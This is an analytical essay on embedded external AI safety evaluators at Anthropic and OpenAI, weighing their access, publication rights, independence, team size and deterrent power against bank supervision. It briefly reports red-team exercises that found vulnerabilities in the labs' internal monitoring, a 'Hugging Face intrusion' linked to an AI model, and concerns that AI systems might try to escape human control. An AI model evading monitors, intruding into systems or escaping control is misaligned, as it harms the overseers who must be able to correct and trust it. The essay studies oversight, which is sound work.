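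Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks starting in early December, with a longer assessment planned for 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

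Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's. It studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

The agreements are strictest about what employees say. Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that managers ignored an alert, but Apollo can't find the record and OpenAI won't confirm the story, the public will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

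Requiring corroboration is reasonable because employees can be wrong or bear a grudge, but the company under examination controls much of the evidence that could corroborate a claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. Readers of Apollo's report could also count a refusal to confirm against the company, if Apollo can explain roughly what the refusal was about.

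Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also can't publish results about models that are only for internal use, so it couldn't tell the public if it found that one behaved like the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The full findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with influence over the company will see them.

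Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

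In Brundage and colleagues' framework, the METR team at Anthropic probably works at the second level, with some of the breadth of the third. The OpenAI evaluators get some of the records typical of the second level, but each examines only one part of the company's work. As thezvi notes, none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

### How much a small team can cover

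Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and thinks the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable.

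Small teams have found weaknesses. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. Neither exercise could establish how many weaknesses remained.

A small team is more likely to detect a common problem than a rare one. If the team of six can examine a randomly chosen tenth of Anthropic's internal tests, and staff forgot to isolate one test from the internet, the team has a 10% chance of examining that test. If staff made the same mistake in ten tests, the team has about a 65% chance of examining at least one of them. It can improve its odds by concentrating on the most dangerous tests, as Gujarat's regulator did with the dirtiest plants, and access to internal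 discussions should help it identify those tests.

Finding qualified people without close ties to the companies is probably a bigger obstacle to larger teams than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times what Congress gives the American testing centre each year. If an embedded evaluator costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, a team of six at each of ten developers, or 60 people in all, would cost $30 million a year. METR's new commitments alone could pay for that for over two years, although they also have to cover the rest of METR's work, including research.

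Accenture, a consulting firm, could supply more people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than METR has. But Accenture has other business with Anthropic and earns money by helping companies and governments use AI. A critical report could upset an important partner and make Accenture's customers nervous.

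Anthropic replies that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic would not ruin it, but the people who manage the relationship could still have a lot to lose. Anthropic has so far given Accenture less access and weaker publication rights than METR, which limits the damage a lenient evaluator could do. Leniency would become a bigger problem if Accenture gradually took over METR's role.

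### Access that the company can withdraw

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards of financial auditing would probably require METR to step aside.

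METR has some protection against pressure, because donations fund it and it promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But it depends on the companies for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independence requires control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. It cites earlier research suggesting that people who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

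METR's embedded team has considerable control over publication but little over how long its arrangement lasts. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a harsh report, although that would attract attention and look like an admission. OpenAI's agreements are shorter, so it can avoid that embarrassment by letting them expire.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Two of them have linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, a link OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the dispute may decide it is safer to say nothing, and evaluators won't know what information they missed.

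The only commitment the leading developers share is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists its signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. A six-week review of selected tests and an embedded team with broad access could both fit such a pledge, so the accord does little to stop companies from choosing the weaker option.

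A more demanding common standard seems possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models. METR has since proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

### The comparison with bank examiners

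Amodei's essay cites as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks, and Anthropic makes the same comparison. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early. Frontier AI companies also know their own risks better than outsiders do, and having evaluators present every day is a sensible way to reduce that advantage.

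Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners answer to a public authority, which can compel a bank to hand over records, order it to change its practices and penalise it if it refuses. A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's team depends on Anthropic for access and can impose consequences only through what it publishes. Krell adds that large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate, and decades of experience of being examined.

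METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who normally keep their findings confidential. It has the right to publish, so outsiders can criticise its reasoning, at least where Anthropic hasn't redacted it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that such openness is essential for now. She considers talk of "auditing" and "verifying" premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts can't yet agree on what counts as safe, they need to see the evidence as well as the evaluator's verdict.

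A government could make AI evaluation more like bank supervision without employing all the evaluators itself. It could require developers to admit outside evaluators, forbid retaliation against staff who talk to them, and have the evaluators send unredacted reports to a regulator with the power to act. Brundage and colleagues include unredacted reports to an oversight body in their third level of assurance. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

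### What publication can deter

When an evaluator can punish a company only by publishing its findings, the penalty in the deterrence condition is the loss of customers, investors and staff from bad publicity. The relevant detection rate is the share of violations that the evaluator both finds and can publish. Suppose a damaging report would cost a company $200 million in lost business. An evaluator that finds 60% of violations and can publish them all would deter shortcuts worth up to $120 million, if we ignore false alarms. If confidentiality rules keep half of those findings secret, the limit falls to $60 million.

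Bad publicity hurts companies more in some situations than in others. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November report appeared, and investors may react strongly to signs of poor management at such a time. A company that believes it is a few months from a decisive lead may care much less. Bad publicity also has little effect if every competitor has an equally bad record, because customers have no better alternative.

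A published finding can lead others to impose heavier penalties. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the attorney general counted the Hugging Face intrusion among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An embedded evaluator's report could give a prosecutor, the European AI Office or an injured company evidence that they would struggle to obtain themselves. Companies therefore have more to fear from publication than a loss of reputation, but they also have a stronger reason to insist on redactions.

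Publication probably works best against broken promises that anyone can understand, such as a test the company skipped or an alert it ignored. A company can argue for months about whether an experiment shows that its model is deceptive, but it can't easily explain away a record showing that nobody was watching a dangerous test. METR can look for such failures at Anthropic and report them, but an evaluator who came across one at OpenAI might need the company's confirmation before telling anyone outside.
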